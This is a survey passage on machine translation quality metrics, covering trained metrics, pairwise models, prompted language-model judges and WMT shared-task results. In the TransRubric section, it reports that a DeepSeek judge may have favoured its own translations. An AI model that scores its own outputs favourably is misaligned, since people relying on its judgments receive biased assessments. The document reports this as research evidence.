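The input names the two languages, including the national variety if the data specify it. This should help the metric detect when a passage ought to stay untranslated, and when a source and translation look alike because they are in two dialects of one language. The last line of the input gives the type of score to predict, either "MQM" or "ESA".

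Training has two stages:

1. The model learns from DA scores from 2015 to 2023, standardised per annotator and averaged per segment. The developers flip their sign and clip them to the range from −1 to 1. It sees the reference and the translation but not the source.
2. The model learns from equal amounts of raw DA scores, labelled "ESA", and MQM scores from 2020 to 2023, labelled "MQM". It now always gets the source, and in some examples the reference too.

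The developers use DA scores in place of ESA scores because only one year of ESA data existed, and they kept it for validation. The two share a scale and have similar distributions. For the second stage, the developers convert DA scores to the MQM scale. A linear conversion, for example, would turn 80 out of 100 into 5 penalty points. The model then has to learn only one scale, with different scoring habits for each label. Earlier versions capped the output at 25, but MetricX-25 has no cap because a paragraph can collect more penalty points than a sentence.

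Juraska and colleagues compared this recipe with simpler ones on the WMT 2024 data, using versions that always had a reference. The table shows their results averaged over the three language pairs with MQM scores and the nine with ESA scores. Segment-level results are tie-calibrated accuracy, and system-level results are SPA.

| Training data | MQM pairs, segment | MQM pairs, system | ESA pairs, segment | ESA pairs, system |
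| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DA only | 0.578 | 0.868 | 0.547 | 0.877 |
| MQM only | 0.600 | 0.847 | 0.542 | 0.865 |
| DA and MQM mixed | 0.599 | 0.849 | 0.549 | 0.878 |
| DA, then MQM | 0.608 | 0.859 | 0.550 | 0.857 |
| DA, then both mixed | 0.611 | 0.858 | 0.551 | 0.871 |

The full recipe was best on single segments. For ranking systems, training on cheap DA ratings alone worked about as well as anything else, even when the test used MQM. For English–Spanish, SPA fell from 0.821 with DA only to 0.779 with the full recipe. Each row comes from a single training run, and system-level results vary a lot, so the differences between them may be due to chance. The segment-level gain from expert data on the MQM pairs is more convincing because it appears in all three pairs.

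The comparison with MetricX-24 gave similar results. MetricX-25 was clearly better at the segment level, especially for Japanese–Chinese (0.577 against 0.539). At the system level, it was better for that pair but worse for English–German and English–Spanish.

### Why the training data need invented errors

Translation systems in WMT almost never return an empty output, so raters have scored almost none. A regression model trained on these ratings learns nothing about empty outputs, but it will still give them a score, which may well be moderate.

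Omissions in real translations are more common but still easy to miss. Suppose a reference has ten sentences of equal length and the translation matches nine of them perfectly but drops the last. If the vector of each text is the average of its sentence vectors, and *v* is the vector of the missing sentence, then

$$h - r = \frac{r - v}{9}$$

When a translation omits one sentence out of ten, its average vector moves by only a ninth of the distance between the missing sentence's vector and the original average. A network that compares averages can therefore treat the loss of a tenth of the content like a slight rewording. Contextual embeddings complicate this calculation, because removing a sentence also changes the vectors of its neighbours, but the longer the text, the less an omitted sentence affects the average.

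The ratings add to the problem. Most translations in the training data are roughly complete, so fluency alone predicts their ratings fairly well, as the translation-only sentinel showed. A model can therefore lower its loss a good deal by rewarding fluent text, even though a translation that stops halfway can be perfectly fluent.

Developers damage good translations on purpose and assign the scores themselves. Sellam and colleagues dropped random words in BLEURT's synthetic data, partly to prepare the metric for empty and truncated outputs. The synthetic examples for MetricX cover missing content, added content, missing punctuation and fluent sentences unrelated to the source. The 2024 version also included empty translations. Many of these examples have the worst score on the old scale, 25. The synthetic examples make up only a small part of the training data in both stages.

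This works only for errors that someone thought of in advance. The developers also set the scores by their own judgment instead of collecting them from raters, so the metric may punish omissions more harshly than readers would. *PEAR* lists the lack of such examples as one of its metric's limitations.

A rule can sometimes detect missing sentences without relying on the trained model. SEGALE-QE, an Nvidia entry at WMT25 built on MetricX, splits the source and the translation into sentences and aligns them. Any sentence without a counterpart gets a penalty of 25, MetricX scores the rest, and the final score is the average. If nine of ten sentences score a perfect 0 and one is missing, the result is 2.5. But the method depends on the alignment, so a translation that freely merges or reorders sentences could be penalized for omissions that did not happen.

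### Learning from comparisons

Regression trains a metric to predict people's ratings, but users mostly want to know which of two translations is better. Suppose people rate two translations 80 and 78. A metric that predicts 78.5 and 79.5 ranks them in the wrong order, with a mean squared error of 2.25. Another that predicts 60 and 58 has an error of 400, even though it ranks them correctly. Training by regression therefore favours the first metric.

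ReMedy (2025), by Shaomu Tan and Christof Monz, instead learns from preferences, using the method by which developers train reward models for chatbots. Its training examples are pairs of translations of one source, in which people rated *h*⁺ higher than *h*⁻. The model gives each translation a score *g*, and the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(g(s, h^+) - g(s, h^-) - m\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

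The margin *m* is larger when the human ratings are further apart, so a stronger preference requires a larger difference in score. With *m* = 0 and scores of 1.2 for the better translation and 0.4 for the worse, the loss is 0.37. If the scores are swapped, it is 1.17. BEER learned from differences in much the same way, but it could only adjust the weights of fixed features, while ReMedy adjusts a whole language model.

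Using differences cancels some of the noise. If a strict rater takes 10 points off both translations, or the source text is so hard that both score badly, the difference between them stays the same. But adding 100 to every score wouldn't change the loss, so Tan and Monz add a term that keeps the scores within a range. Even then, a metric can't learn from comparisons alone whether the better of two translations is good enough to publish.

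ReMedy compares translations only in training and afterwards scores each one separately. PEAR takes two translations as input whenever it is used. The source and both translations, *a* and *b*, form one sequence, and the encoder's token vectors, averaged over each text, give *h*ₛ, *h*ₐ and *h*ᵦ. As in COMET, the model then computes products and differences. For *k* = *a* or *b*,

$$\varphi_k = \big[\,h_k;\; h_k \odot h_s;\; |h_k - h_s|\,\big], \qquad \hat{\Delta}_{ab} = \alpha\,\big(u(\varphi_a) - u(\varphi_b)\big)$$

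Here *u* is a small network and α is a positive scaling factor that the model learns. A positive result means that *a* is better, and its size estimates by how much. The training target is the difference between the human ratings, *y*ₐ − *y*ᵦ:

$$L = \ell_\delta\big(\hat{\Delta}_{ab} - (y_a - y_b)\big) + \lambda\,\big(\hat{\Delta}_{ab} + \hat{\Delta}_{ba}\big)^2$$

The function ℓ is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of the error up to δ and linearly beyond that. With δ = 1, an error of 4 gives a loss of 3.5 instead of the 8 given by half the square, so a few extreme ratings have less influence. The second term trains the model to reverse the sign of its prediction when the two translations swap places. If the model predicts +3 in one order and −1 in the other, this term is 4λ. It is zero only when the two predictions sum to zero.

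An earlier metric, MT-Ranker, also takes two translations but only predicts which is better. It can't predict a tie, which is a serious limitation because experts often score two translations equally.

The best evidence for PEAR's design comes from a controlled comparison with ordinary reference-free metrics that used the same language models and were trained on the same ratings. The only difference was whether the model scored one translation or compared two. The figures are averages of SPA and tie-calibrated accuracy on the three MQM language pairs of WMT 2024. "Distilled" means the training data also included errors marked by GPT-4.1 mini in language pairs without human MQM data.

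| Size and data | One translation | Two translations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 560 million parameters | 0.686 | 0.694 |
| 560 million, distilled | 0.690 | 0.700 |
| 3.5 billion parameters | 0.690 | 0.698 |
| 3.5 billion, distilled | 0.694 | 0.701 |

The gain is about one percentage point or less, but it appears in every row, and the small model that compares two translations does at least as well as the large one that scores them separately. The distilled rows also make the families of metrics harder to separate, since this supervised metric learns partly from the outputs of a prompted judge.

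Comparing every pair of systems takes a lot of computation, because each pair needs a pass over the whole test set. PEAR can instead compare each system with one fixed translation, which takes only one pass per system. The fixed translation can be a human reference, but machine output works about as well. PEAR's standing among the metrics hardly changed even when the fixed translation came from a system that human raters had placed far below the others. This suggests that PEAR uses the fixed translation as a common point of comparison rather than as an example of a correct translation.

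COMET-poly, by Maike Züfle and colleagues (2025), still predicts an absolute score but also takes other translations of the same source as input. The version that Lavie and colleagues tested uses two translations from competing systems and was trained on DA, ESA and MQM ratings converted to one scale. The extra translations don't need human ratings. If both contain "Italian" where the translation under test has "Spanish", the disagreement is a useful warning. Züfle and colleagues report that adding one translation raised the segment-level Kendall correlation with human ratings from 0.079 to 0.118. Another version, which retrieves similar translations along with their human scores, improved the correlation by about as much.

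cESA is based on the same idea. COMET-poly shares cESA's side effect, because a system's score can depend on which other systems provided the context. If those systems make the same mistake, their agreement could also make a correct translation look wrong.

### The entries of 2026

The 2026 round was harder for metrics that learn from past ratings. WMT (2026) required entries to predict cESA scores, for which hardly any earlier data existed. Its references were either corrected machine translations or automatically generated and selected, whereas professionals had translated the 2025 references from scratch. COMET-22 and xCOMET-XXL, both trained before these changes, averaged 0.736 and 0.681 in the official figures reprinted in *Hy-MT3*. The best official entry, a prompted judge, averaged 0.830.

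Several new entries used no training. FACET, by Kim and colleagues, prompts GPT-4.1 mini three times. One prompt checks accuracy using the source and the translation, another checks fluency using only the translation, and the third checks whether names and terms stay consistent across the whole translated document. The score is the negative of the summed severities of all errors found. The consistency check changed about 10% of segment scores but barely changed the ranking of systems.

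*Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes an even simpler method, a reference-free prompt that asks OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off, for a score and no explanation. Each request contains up to 20 segments, which saves tokens. Scoring the entire official test set took 68 million input tokens and 11 million output tokens.

Pterodactyl isn't a supervised metric, but Garland and Berger chose its prompt and model using human ESA annotations from two language pairs. Their main criterion was how well the scores separated error-free segments from the rest, measured by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen error-free segment scores higher than a randomly chosen segment with errors. They discarded prompts that did no better than CometKiwi and xCOMET.

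WMT's task of finding error-free segments also required a threshold score. The best threshold on old data might be wrong under cESA, so the prompted metric's developers preferred a prompt that gave good results over a wide range of thresholds to one with a higher but narrower peak. A supervised metric can't be adjusted as easily when annotators change their habits. Its users can also move the threshold, but its parameters were fitted to the old habits.

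Garland and Berger had no ratings for Northern Sámi, so they took 2,000 segments, left half unchanged and added errors to the rest, including missing words, extra words, wrong punctuation and pasted source text. MetricX's developers use the same method, but Garland and Berger used the errors to test a prompt. They call the data artificial and no substitute for real translations. They also entered a variant that used a newer model for Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian, because they could not tell in advance whether it would do better on those languages.

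Researchers still develop small trained models. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organisers' findings paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". Outside the shared task, Abubacar, Bauer and Kanojia, in *Parameter-Efficient Quality Estimation via Frozen Recursive Models*, tested reference-free scoring on eight language pairs with little training data. They left the language model's embeddings fixed and trained only a small network on top, as RUSE did in 2018. With 37 times fewer trainable parameters, this approach matched the results of fine-tuning. The quality of the embeddings mattered more than the design of the network, which suggests that much of the progress since RUSE came from better language models.

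## General language models prompted to judge

A fine-tuned metric learns from human ratings what counts as a good translation. For a prompted judge, a developer defines a good translation in words and sends that definition, with the translation to be judged, to a language model without changing the model's parameters. This requires no ratings, although developers often use some to choose between prompts, as Garland and Berger did. A developer can change the definition of quality by editing the prompt instead of collecting new data.

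### Asking for a score

Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, introduced GEMBA (GPT Estimation Metric Based Assessment). Applied to the Italian sentence from the start, its main prompt has these parts:

1. An instruction to score a translation from Italian to English from 0 to 100, where 0 means "no meaning preserved" and 100 means "perfect meaning and grammar".
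2. The source, "Non parliamo italiano".
3. A human reference, if there is one.
4. The translation, "I don't speak Spanish!"
5. The word "Score:", which the model continues.

If the model continues with "20", the segment's score is 20. If the model adds an explanation, a program keeps only the first number. If the reply contains no valid score, the program makes the model's output more random and prompts it again. A system's score is the average over its segments.

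On the WMT 2022 data, GEMBA with GPT-4 put 89.8% of system pairs in the same order as the MQM experts, compared with 85.0% for MetricX-XXL, the best official metric that year, and 70.8% for BLEU. Without references, it still reached 87.6%. The test had 274 pairs, so GEMBA ordered 13 more correctly than MetricX-XXL. The method needed at least GPT-3.5 to produce useful scores. GPT-2 and the smallest GPT-3 model gave no usable answers, and two larger GPT-3 models did about as well as guessing.

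GEMBA was less impressive on single segments. For Chinese–English, its Kendall correlation with the experts was 0.38, below COMET-22 and MetricX-XXL (both 0.43).

### Coarse scores

GPT-4 used only a few of the available scores. With the reference-free prompt, 60.6% of its scores were 95, 14.1% were 100, and 13.0% were 90. Two of these scores drawn at random would be equal about 41% of the time. Translations of the same sentence tie even more often, since they tend to be similar in quality.

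Using only a few distinct scores does little harm when comparing whole systems, as a constructed example shows. Suppose a judge gives a score of 95 to 70% of system A's segments and 60% of system B's, and a score of 80 to all the others. The averages are 90.5 and 89.0, and over a thousand segments chance is unlikely to reverse that order. But if the scores are independent, the two systems tie on 54% of the segments, A wins 28% and B wins 18%. For a particular sentence, the scores usually don't show which translation is better, and when they do differ, they often favor the wrong one.

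*The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) found the same clustering in Google's PaLM and PaLM-2 models. Adding a few rated translations to the prompt almost never improved the scores. One PaLM-2 model had never answered 79 until the prompt included a single example with that score, and then 79 became its most common answer. The model seems to have copied the number instead of learning how strict to be.

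### Asking for errors

The alternative is to have the model list errors and let a program compute the score. AutoMQM, a method by Fernandes and colleagues, prompts the model to list every major and minor error with its category, then subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor error, the usual MQM penalties. If the model lists "Spanish" as a major error and "I" as a minor one, the translation scores −6. Without examples, the models' lists were uninformative or hard for a program to read, so the prompt needs to include a few translations that experts have annotated.

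The table compares ways of using the largest PaLM-2 model tested, all with reference translations. The system-level figures cover three language pairs, one more than AutoMQM's test. The segment-level figures are tie-calibrated accuracy.

| Metric | System pairs in the right order | Segments, English–German | Segments, Chinese–English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM-2, prompted for a score | 90.1% | 56.3% | 51.1% |
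| PaLM-2, prompted for errors | – | 59.1% | 51.8% |
| PaLM-2, fine-tuned on ratings | 87.6% | 61.1% | 52.6% |
| MetricX-XXL | 85.0% | 61.1% | 54.6% |

Asking the model to list errors closed part of the segment-level gap and produced scores that were spread much more like the experts'. Fine-tuning helped more. Ties can't explain the whole gap, because tie-calibrated accuracy gives credit for correct ties. The AutoMQM row slightly overstates the method's performance, because Fernandes and colleagues used the examples that had done best on the test data. At the system level, asking for errors got only two more of the 169 system pairs right than asking for a score, on the two language pairs where they tested both prompts.

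The error lists were useful but imprecise. The large model found more than half of the words that experts had marked as part of major errors, but it marked about five words per error, while the experts marked about two.

AutoMQM's examples came from the language pair under test, so it could not be used for most languages. *GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) used the same three examples for every language pair. On the WMT 2023 test, whose human ratings nobody had seen, GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4 ranked 96.5% of system pairs correctly, more than any other metric. It placed third on a combined measure that also counted single segments.

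The prompt originally included a category for locale errors, such as the wrong format for a date or currency. GPT-3.5 Turbo placed 32% of all the errors it flagged in this category. For example, it flagged "Euros" in a correct translation of a Czech sentence giving an admission price of 16.50 euros. Removing the category raised system-level accuracy by 1.7 points on Microsoft's Czech and German data, but lowered it by 0.2 points over 15 languages and by 3.3 points on the WMT 2022 data. A prompt change that looks like an obvious correction can therefore make a judge less accurate on other data.

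Public test sets may also make prompted judges look better than they are, because the models could have seen the data in training. GEMBA-MQM with GPT-3.5 Turbo was well ahead of CometKiwi on the public WMT 2022 data (86.5% against 78.8%) but slightly behind it on Microsoft's unpublished data (78.4% against 79.9%). Leaked test data could explain the difference, but the unpublished ratings were also a form of direct assessment, which CometKiwi was trained to predict. Kocmi and Federmann themselves advised caution about using GPT-based scores to claim progress in research, because OpenAI can change or withdraw a model at any time.

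### Reasoning models and rubrics

Reasoning models generate a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. In *TASER*, Maheswaran, Carini and colleagues (2025) used one, OpenAI's o3, as a judge. They prompted it to compare the meaning of the source and translation first, then check fluency and grammar, and then combine the findings into a score from 1 to 100. This worked better with o3 than the simple open-ended prompts that had suited earlier models.

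On the WMT 2024 data, TASER without references had a soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) of 0.872, ahead of xCOMET at 0.861. On single segments it scored 0.584, just behind two trained metrics, MetaMetrics-MT (0.596) and MetricX-24 (0.586). More reasoning made no clear difference, as SPA at the high setting was 0.867 without references and 0.868 with them. TASER's four variants differed by up to 0.008, so its lead of 0.011 over xCOMET is weak evidence that reasoning helps. Maheswaran and colleagues also changed the prompt and the model together, and they warn that o3 may have seen the test data.

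A rubric breaks quality down into separate points for the judge to check. *Hy-MT3* describes Tencent's TransRubric, which gives a language model the source, the translation, any instructions the translator had to follow and, optionally, a reference. The judge lists each problem with its type (such as completeness, accuracy, terminology or failure to follow instructions) and severity, then gives a score from 0 to 100. TransRubric averaged 0.832 on the WMT26 test, compared with 0.830 for an official entry that used the same underlying model, so the rubric added little accuracy.

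The list of problems is more useful to developers than an average score, which would not show where an improvement came from. On 5,000 real requests, TransRubric found omissions or additions in 21.2% of the translations by Tencent's previous model and in 5.5% of those by its new one.

For these comparisons, Tencent averaged the scores of two judges. One of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also one of the translation systems being compared. Its reasoning-mode translations had the highest average on the general translation tests under TransRubric, but came fourth under a GEMBA judge based on a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. This is consistent with a model favouring its own translations, although the two judges also used different prompts.

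FACET, the WMT26 entry by Kim and colleagues, has separate prompts for accuracy, fluency and consistency. All three tell the model to rate errors from 1 to 4. The accuracy and fluency prompts also tell it to drop any objection it would have to phrase with "might" or "could". Errors rated 2, 1 and 3 give a segment a score of −6.

The German translation of a Czech article about a workshop that made files (the metalworking tool) called the building a brush factory in the headline and a grinding shop in the text. The consistency prompt revealed the mismatch, but the accuracy prompt did not reveal that both names were wrong.

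In FACET's system rankings, human translations made by correcting machine output had an average rank of 1.3, better than any system, while human translations from scratch averaged 13.3. The two kinds of translation mostly covered different languages, but in the two language pairs that had both, Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese, the corrected version ranked first and the one from scratch ranked fifteenth.

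Kim and colleagues offer two possible explanations. FACET may score polished text higher than a first draft, whoever wrote it. Or a judge without a reference may accept translations that follow the structure of the source, as corrected machine output does, and give lower scores to the freer translations people write from scratch. The second explanation would mean that prompted judges are biased towards literal translations, as BLEU was. Kim and colleagues wrote before WMT released its human ratings, and say that the two explanations can't be separated without those ratings.

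### Smaller open models

Many companies can't send confidential text to an outside provider. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) therefore tested three open models with at most 30 billion parameters, which can run on a company's own hardware. They used a single prompt to have each model identify errors, correct each one, score the translation from 0 to 100 and write a fully corrected version. The translations came from WMT25 and covered Czech to German, English to Italian and English to Ukrainian, with 18 to 20 systems per language pair.

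| Judge or metric | Average SPA |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 |
| GEMBA-V2 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.82 |
| COMET-22 (two language pairs) | 0.73 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.72 |
| MetricX-25, without references | 0.71 |
| One human annotator against another | 0.71 |
| CometKiwi 22 | 0.60 |

The two larger open models came close to GEMBA-V2, which combines ten runs of a commercial model for every segment. All three had a higher SPA than the human annotators did with each other, but this comparison favours the models. Guttmann and colleagues compared each model with the average of two annotators, but they compared each human with only one other annotator, and a single annotator is noisier than an average.

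On single segments, all three open models did worse than the trained metrics. Their scores clustered around certain values, though the annotators' scores did too, especially for English–Italian. The models also reported many errors that were not there. For Czech–German, a filter that removed duplicates and quoted phrases that did not occur in the translation discarded 50% of Qwen's errors and 7% of those from Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. Even after filtering, the best open model's F1 for locating errors was about 10%, compared with 18% for Gemini and 30 to 37% between two human annotators.

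The choice of model also matters for less common languages. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used GEMBA to decide which English translations of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, a person should check first. A stronger scoring model worked better than a weaker one. Checking the riskiest 10% would have caught 47% of the translations with major errors, according to the author labels. A judge that often can't rank two similar translations can still help find bad ones, but this check would have missed more than half of the translations with major errors.

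### Dialogue and other kinds of text

To judge a dialogue reply, a developer replaces the source with the conversation and describes a different quality. G-Eval, which Yang Liu and other researchers at Microsoft published in 2023, does this for summaries and dialogue. The prompt describes one criterion, such as how engaging a reply is. The model first turns the criterion into a list of evaluation steps, and these become part of the prompt for scoring. G-Eval then uses the probability *p*(*s*) that the model assigns to each possible score *s*:

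$$\text{score} = \sum_{s} s \cdot p(s)$$

G-Eval averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Suppose the model gives one reply a 2 with probability 0.7 and a 3 with probability 0.3, and another reply the same scores with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Taking the most likely score would give both replies a 2, but G-Eval gives them 2.3 and 2.1. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so G-Eval estimated them from how often each score appeared in 20 sampled answers.

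LLM-Eval, by Yen-Ting Lin and Yun-Nung Chen (2023), saves computation by using a single prompt to have a language model rate a reply's content, grammar, relevance and appropriateness.

*Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of how well such judges work on tasks other than translation and in languages other than English. No team submitted a valid entry, so the organisers ran popular models themselves. The models first answered open-ended questions, such as a request for a news article about a new shopping centre, and summarised product and restaurant reviews written in several languages. People rated the results from 1 to 7 on criteria such as naturalness and coherence. They rated 16 systems on 46 questions in each of ten languages, and 17 systems on 18 summaries per language.

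The organisers then gave language models the same instructions as the human raters, with a separate prompt for each criterion. For translation, they used a GEMBA prompt based on WMT's instructions to annotators. Each cell in the table shows system-level agreement with people, then segment-level accuracy with ties included.

| Judge | Open-ended answers | Summaries | Translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
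| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 / 0.57 | 0.91 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.49 |
| Command A (111B) | 0.93 / 0.57 | 0.91 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 / 0.44 | 0.72 / 0.39 | 0.66 / 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 0.37 | 0.54 / 0.29 |

Large models ranked systems well in all three tasks, but Mistral 7B did little better than chance on open-ended answers and translation. The large models did well partly because the systems were easy to tell apart, with people's average ratings of their open-ended answers ranging from 4.27 to 6.13.

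Agreement on single outputs was much lower. GPT-4.1 gave perfect scores to almost all the summaries from four to nine of the systems, yet it still ranked the systems about as well as any other judge. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the judges' system rankings may depend on incidental properties of the text instead of the qualities named in the prompt.

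## What the translation shared tasks found, 2017 to 2026

WMT has tested metrics every year since 2008. The organisers have repeatedly changed the languages, the human ratings and the measure of agreement, so scores from different years aren't comparable. The rankings of metrics within a year are more useful.

### 2017 to 2020: crowd ratings as the standard

In 2017, WMT tested metrics on translation between English and seven other languages, using direct assessment (DA) as the human standard for the first time. Trained metrics led at the segment level for translation into English, with Blend first in 2017 and RUSE first in 2018. Blend used regression on DA ratings to combine the scores of existing metrics.

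A reliable direct assessment (DA) score for a single segment needs about 15 ratings, and WMT rarely had that many. The organisers therefore turned the scores into comparisons between two translations of the same source, and counted a pair only if the scores were at least 25 points apart. This removed a lot of noise, but also the close cases, where developers most need a metric.

In 2019, 13 research groups entered 24 metrics. Ten used no reference translations, because WMT had invited quality estimation systems to compete as metrics. The organisers concluded that metrics had trouble with single segments and with strong systems, though the conclusion about strong systems was based on only four systems per language pair.

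COMET, BLEURT and Prism took part in the 2020 shared task, when ten groups submitted 27 metrics. Professionals hired by Freitag and colleagues later ranked the translation systems very differently from that year's raters, so the 2020 results are weak evidence about which metrics are best.

### 2021 to 2024: expert ratings of a few language pairs

In 2021 the organisers of the metrics task stopped relying on WMT's general ratings and paid for their own expert annotation with MQM. They could afford it only for English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English. They also changed the main system-level measure from Pearson correlation to pairwise accuracy, and in 2024 to soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). Shayegh and Kazemi call expert MQM the established standard for testing metrics in this period.

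The 2022 round used the same language pairs, with texts from news, social media, online shops and customer chats. The organisers ranked the metrics on many tests and averaged the ranks. MetricX-XXL came first with 1.20, followed by COMET-22 with 1.32. The best reference-free metric, CometKiwi, averaged 2.70. YiSi-1 averaged 3.27 and chrF 4.70. The organisers told researchers to stop using BLEU.

In 2023 the language pairs were Chinese–English, Hebrew–English and English–German, and the English–German segments were whole paragraphs. Each metric's overall score was a weighted average over ten tests. An ensemble of xCOMET models led with 0.825, while YiSi-1 reached 0.754, BLEU 0.696 and chrF 0.694. A baseline that scored systems at random got 0.529, so BLEU's score was only a little over halfway between the random baseline's and the best metric's.

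The organisers also found that poor references had distorted some of the 2023 results, and they tried to remedy this by building artificial references from system outputs that experts had rated highly. *REBEAL* (2026) later examined the references from 2022 to 2024. WMT's experts annotate the human reference in the same way as the machine translations, so its errors can be counted too. *REBEAL* first excluded errors in the source text and errors that the organisers had planted to test the annotators' attention. It concluded, as its title states, that human references are no longer the best translation.

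By 2024 many of the competing translation systems were large language models, and the organisers wanted to know whether metrics trained on the output of older systems still worked. The pairs were English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese. These are some of the average scores over six tests, one at each level for each language pair:

| Metric | Average score, 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| MetaMetrics-MT | 0.725 |
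| MetricX-24 | 0.721 |
| xCOMET | 0.719 |
| GEMBA-ESA, reference-free | 0.711 |
| COMET-22 | 0.688 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.650 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.630 |
| chrF | 0.608 |
| BLEU | 0.589 |

Trained metrics still did well, and the top three were statistically tied. GEMBA-ESA, a prompted judge, was close behind. The sentinel metric, which is given neither the source nor a reference, did better than YiSi-1, chrF and BLEU. Some of the agreement between trained metrics and experts in 2024 may therefore have come from recognising polished text.

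### 2025: more languages and harder texts

In 2025, Lavie and colleagues merged the metrics task with the quality estimation task and changed most of the test. The number of language pairs rose from three to 16. Thirteen were from English into other languages, including Bhojpuri, Maasai and Egyptian Arabic, and the other three were Czech into German, Czech into Ukrainian, and Japanese into Chinese. The texts were news, short stories, social media posts and speech transcripts, and most segments were as long as a paragraph. A program selected source texts that it predicted would be hard to translate. Each language pair had translations from about 20 systems.

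Because there were so many languages to cover, people rated only two of the 16 language pairs, Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean, with MQM. They rated the other 14 with ESA. Professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 of the 16 pairs.

The 48 metrics included nine baselines and 12 general language models that the organisers prompted themselves. As in 2024, the measures were SPA for systems and tie-calibrated accuracy for segments. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs with references.

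| Metric | Type | SPA, system level | Accuracy, segment level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | prompted judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER, with references | prompted judge | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | prompted judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-V2 | prompted judge | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | unsupervised | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | fixed rule | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | unsupervised | 0.770 | 0.553 |
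| BLEU | fixed rule | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25, with references | supervised | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | supervised | 0.709 | 0.539 |

Prompted judges were best at ranking translation systems. On single segments, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the top three places, ahead of all supervised metrics and prompted judges. TASER with references had the highest average across the system and segment levels, at 0.698.

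At the segment level, YiSi-1 and COMET-22 were only 0.019 apart. The system-level result was more surprising: COMET-22 was 0.080 behind chrF and 0.061 behind BLEU, which the organisers had told people to abandon three years earlier. MetricX-25 was new and had much more recent training data, but it didn't do much better.

Metrics still did better with references. TASER scored 0.549 on single segments with references and 0.499 without, and its SPA was 0.846 with them and 0.833 without. MetricX-25 had an SPA of 0.727 in the version that used references and 0.681 in the version that did not. These comparisons are more convincing than those between different metrics because both versions in each pair use the same underlying model.

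English–Italian and English–Maasai had no reference translations. GEMBA-V2 had the highest SPA on these pairs (0.764), followed by two other prompted judges. On single segments, TASER scored highest (0.528), followed by MetricX-25 (0.514) and GEMBA-V2 (0.512).

Lavie and colleagues also updated their estimates of how much two systems' metric scores must differ before people are likely to see a significant difference between the systems. At 80% confidence, the threshold was 3.0 points for BLEU, 2.8 for chrF and 6.1 for GPT-4.1. For COMET-22 it was 0.017, within the 0.017 to 0.021 range found for single language pairs in 2024. COMET-22's scale seems to have stayed stable even though its ranking of systems got worse.

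### Possible causes of the 2025 reversal

Lavie and colleagues were surprised that word and character matching did so well. They suggest possible reasons: the texts were harder, the segments were longer, each language pair had fewer segments, and the languages and translation quality varied more. All of this changed in the same year, so the results can't show how much each change mattered. Segment length and language plausibly affected COMET-22, because it learned mostly from ratings of single sentences in the language pairs WMT covered from 2017 to 2019.

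The organisers tested one other explanation. SPA repeatedly reshuffles segment scores between two systems and averages them, but BLEU and chrF don't compute a system's score by averaging its segments. They therefore recalculated the results with ordinary pairwise accuracy, which uses each metric's proper system score.

| Metric | SPA | Pairwise accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
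| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.795 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.783 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.767 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.701 |

Using pairwise accuracy instead of SPA changed very little, so the choice of SPA does not explain why BLEU and chrF did so well. The main difference was that SPA separated the metrics into 20 significantly different groups, while pairwise accuracy produced only 10.

A better explanation for part of the gap is that developers had tuned some of the translation systems to trained metrics. Without those systems, COMET-22 was 0.016 behind chrF instead of 0.080, but in 2024 it was well ahead on the overall average.

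The organisers' choice of data may also have contributed. They used automatic metrics to help decide which systems people would rate, so a system that those metrics overrated was more likely to be included. They also had people rate only the half of the texts on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. This saves money on rating near-identical translations, but it also selects texts on which chrF detects clear differences. The organisers don't list either choice as a possible cause, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

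For prompted judges, the low segment-level results probably have a different cause, which is tied scores. The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a text the same score, so its accuracy equals the share of pairs that people tied. That share was 0.193 in 2025, compared with 0.429 on the English–German data from 2024. The drop is most likely because ESA annotators choose from a scale of 0 to 100, while under MQM all translations without errors get the same score. A judge that gives many translations a 95 therefore gained less accuracy from its ties in 2025. Tie calibration can't fix this, because it can merge close scores but can't separate equal ones.

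The wider range of quality also meant that some systems translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, such as standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, which rarely happened in earlier test sets. The organisers' filter for choosing systems had not caught this. The organisers tested how well each metric could find translations that people had scored below 10 out of 100, using the threshold that gave the metric its best F1.

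| Target language | Second human annotator | Best metric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 67% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% |

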